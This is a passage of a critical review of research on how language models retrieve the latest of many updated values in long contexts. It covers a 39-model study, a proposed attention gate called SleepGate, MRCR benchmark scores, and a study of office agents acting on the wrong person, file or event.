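The paper attributes the advantage of first values to the direction of attention. Every later token can attend to the first tokens, while few can attend to the last ones, so early material may gain more influence. The researchers conclude that attention inherently protects early material, but they measured only answers and acknowledge in their limitations that the explanation is unconfirmed.

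Their scores also count against the strongest version of the claim. All 39 models are transformers, but the gap between their scores for first and latest values ranges from 8 points in Claude Opus 4.5 to 164 in o1. The published scores give an average gap of 17 points for the seven Claude models and 81 for the other 32. Attention to earlier tokens therefore doesn't make a large gap unavoidable, and something that differs between developers, perhaps training, must have a large effect.

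The layout of the test may explain part of the gap. The stream opened with 46 pairs, one for each item, so all the first values stood together with no outdated values among them. The latest values were scattered. With updates in random order, someone reading backwards from the end would have to cover about 200 updates on average to find the latest value of all 46 items:

46 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/46) ≈ 203

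About 157 of those updates would be outdated. Wang and Sun found that when updates came in a fixed order instead of a random one, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a threshold that depended on the model, then fell to near zero. This suggests that accuracy depends on how predictable the positions of the latest values are. A fairer comparison would end the stream with a block of 46 updates, one per item, to mirror the block at the start.

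Another result fits poorly with the proposed mechanism. With 200 or more values per item, accuracy on latest values varied from above 85% to below 5% between sessions. The researchers suggest that this happens because attention must settle on either an early or a late value. But each response covered 46 items. If the choice were made independently for each item, with even odds, accuracy would stay near 50%, with a standard deviation of about 7 points. The swings suggest that the answers in a response are right or wrong together, as they might be if the model settled on one way of going through the stream before giving its first answer.

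The two studies also disagree about which outdated values models give by mistake. In the 39-model study, when each item had three values, wrong answers about the latest value came mostly from the beginning of the stream, whereas Wang and Sun found errors close to the latest value when there were few updates. With more values, the average position of wrong answers in the 39-model study moved towards the middle, as it would if models chose among the outdated values at random. A preference for early values would have kept the average near the start.

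### A gate that suppresses outdated values

In *Learning to Forget*, Xie (2026) proposes changing the model so that it pays less attention to outdated values. Xie assumes that attention treats all n values of an item alike, so that the latest one has a 1/n chance of being chosen, and takes this to match Wang and Sun's curve. It does not match, because a model given three values would then be right only 33% of the time, and many of Wang and Sun's models were always right with three values.

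The proposed system, SleepGate, marks an entry in the model's working memory when a later entry concerns the same item. A small network gives each entry a retention score r between 0 and 1, and the model adds 5 × log r to that entry's attention score. If r is 0.01, this multiplies the entry's softmax weight, before normalization, by 0.01⁵, or one ten-billionth.

Xie tested this on a four-layer transformer with 793,000 parameters. Each prompt contained updates to a single item, and each row of the table covers 200 prompts.

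| Values for the item | Accuracy with the gate | Outdated values returned with the gate | Accuracy of the ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.5% | 0% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 0% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| 15 | 73.5% | 23.5% | 3.0% |
| 30 | 16.5% | 62.0% | 2.5% |

The ordinary transformer correctly answered only 8% of the prompts that contained a single value and therefore had no interference. It had not learned to look up a value, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much interference the gate removes. The gate was also trained on labels that identified the outdated entries.

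With 30 values, the gate mostly failed. Xie suggests that the 29 outdated entries each get a little attention and together outweigh the latest one. At r = 0.01 this is impossible, because 29 entries with equal attention scores would together get about three billionths of the latest entry's weight. More likely, the gate gave high scores to outdated entries or a low score to the latest one. No one has tested whether the method would help a full-sized language model.

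### Eight similar items in a million tokens

Current models easily find a single fact in a long text. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash did this accurately wherever the fact appeared, even when the text nearly reached the model's input limit. The task is harder when the text contains similar items. The MRCR benchmark hides several similar items in a long conversation and asks for a particular one, such as the second poem about tapirs (LLM Stats, *OpenAI-MRCR*). Developers now usually report results for the version with eight similar items.

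Scores on this version rose quickly during 2026. For conversations of 512,000 to one million tokens, the website CodingFleet lists 36.6% for GPT-5.4, 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 74.0% for GPT-5.5. At the same length, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September. Between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, those two models scored 91.5% and 100%. Willison (2026) commented in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI may have overcome a lasting difficulty with long texts.

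The best model therefore has little trouble with this test, and only above 512,000 tokens. The result does not extend to every model or setting. OpenAI reports each model's best score across all levels of reasoning effort, so answers produced with less reasoning may be less accurate. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) warns against comparing MRCR scores from different sources, partly because the reasoning settings differ.

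MRCR also has far fewer competing items. The model picks one item out of eight, whereas in the tests of repeated updates it must find the latest of several hundred values for each of 46 items. Neither study of repeated updates tested models released after 2025, so we can't tell from these scores how GPT-6 Astra would handle a long stream of updates.

### The right tool and the wrong Alex

An agent that uses tools to send emails or edit files may act on the wrong item if it confuses two similar ones. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) tested five models from Amazon, Anthropic and Meta on 60 tasks in simulated office systems, using requests such as "email Alex about the launch" when there was more than one Alex. The models always chose the right tool, but under the four methods that required them to act, they used it on the wrong person, file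 or event in 24% to 26% of runs.

This figure combines tasks where the request and the available records determine the answer with tasks where they do not, such as a request to delete an outdated launch plan when the records contain more than one. The right response is then to ask the user which one to delete, but these four methods did not allow it. Suresh Babu and Indukuri also tested a confidence gate, which let the model act only if one candidate was clearly ahead of the others. The table separates the two kinds of task, and its run counts are calculated from the published percentages.

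| Kind of task | Outcome | Had to act | Confidence gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly ambiguous (25 runs) | Acted on a guess | 25 | 0 |
| | Asked or held back | 0 | 25 |
| Answer determined (275 runs) | Acted on the right target | 222 | 95 |
| | Acted on the wrong target | 53 | 0 |
| | Asked or held back | 0 | 180 |

With the ambiguous tasks excluded, the models that had to act were wrong 53 times out of 275, or 19%. The gate prevented all of these errors, but it also held back in 180 runs where the answer was available. Suresh Babu and Indukuri report no unnecessary questions, but they counted only tasks with a single plausible candidate. This much caution may be worthwhile for deleting files, but it would make an agent tiresome to use for finding a document to read.

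Of the 53 errors, 40 came from eight calendar tasks in which the right event depended on details such as time or purpose. All five models chose the wrong event in every run of these tasks, typically an internal meeting about the launch instead of the launch event. With a tie, the models would have picked the right event in some runs by chance. The errors look more like wrong matches, in which another event fits the wording of the request better than the intended one. The answer key may also be wrong if the tasks specify the event less clearly than their designers believed.

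The remaining 13 errors came from tasks where people or objects shared a name, or where one name appeared in several systems. Models chose wrongly in 20% of these runs. If the records contain two people called Alex, the model has to use other details to tell which one the request means. It could choose wrongly because it binds those details weakly to each Alex, or because it tends to pick whichever Alex comes first in the records. Repeating each task with the records in a different order would help distinguish these explanations.
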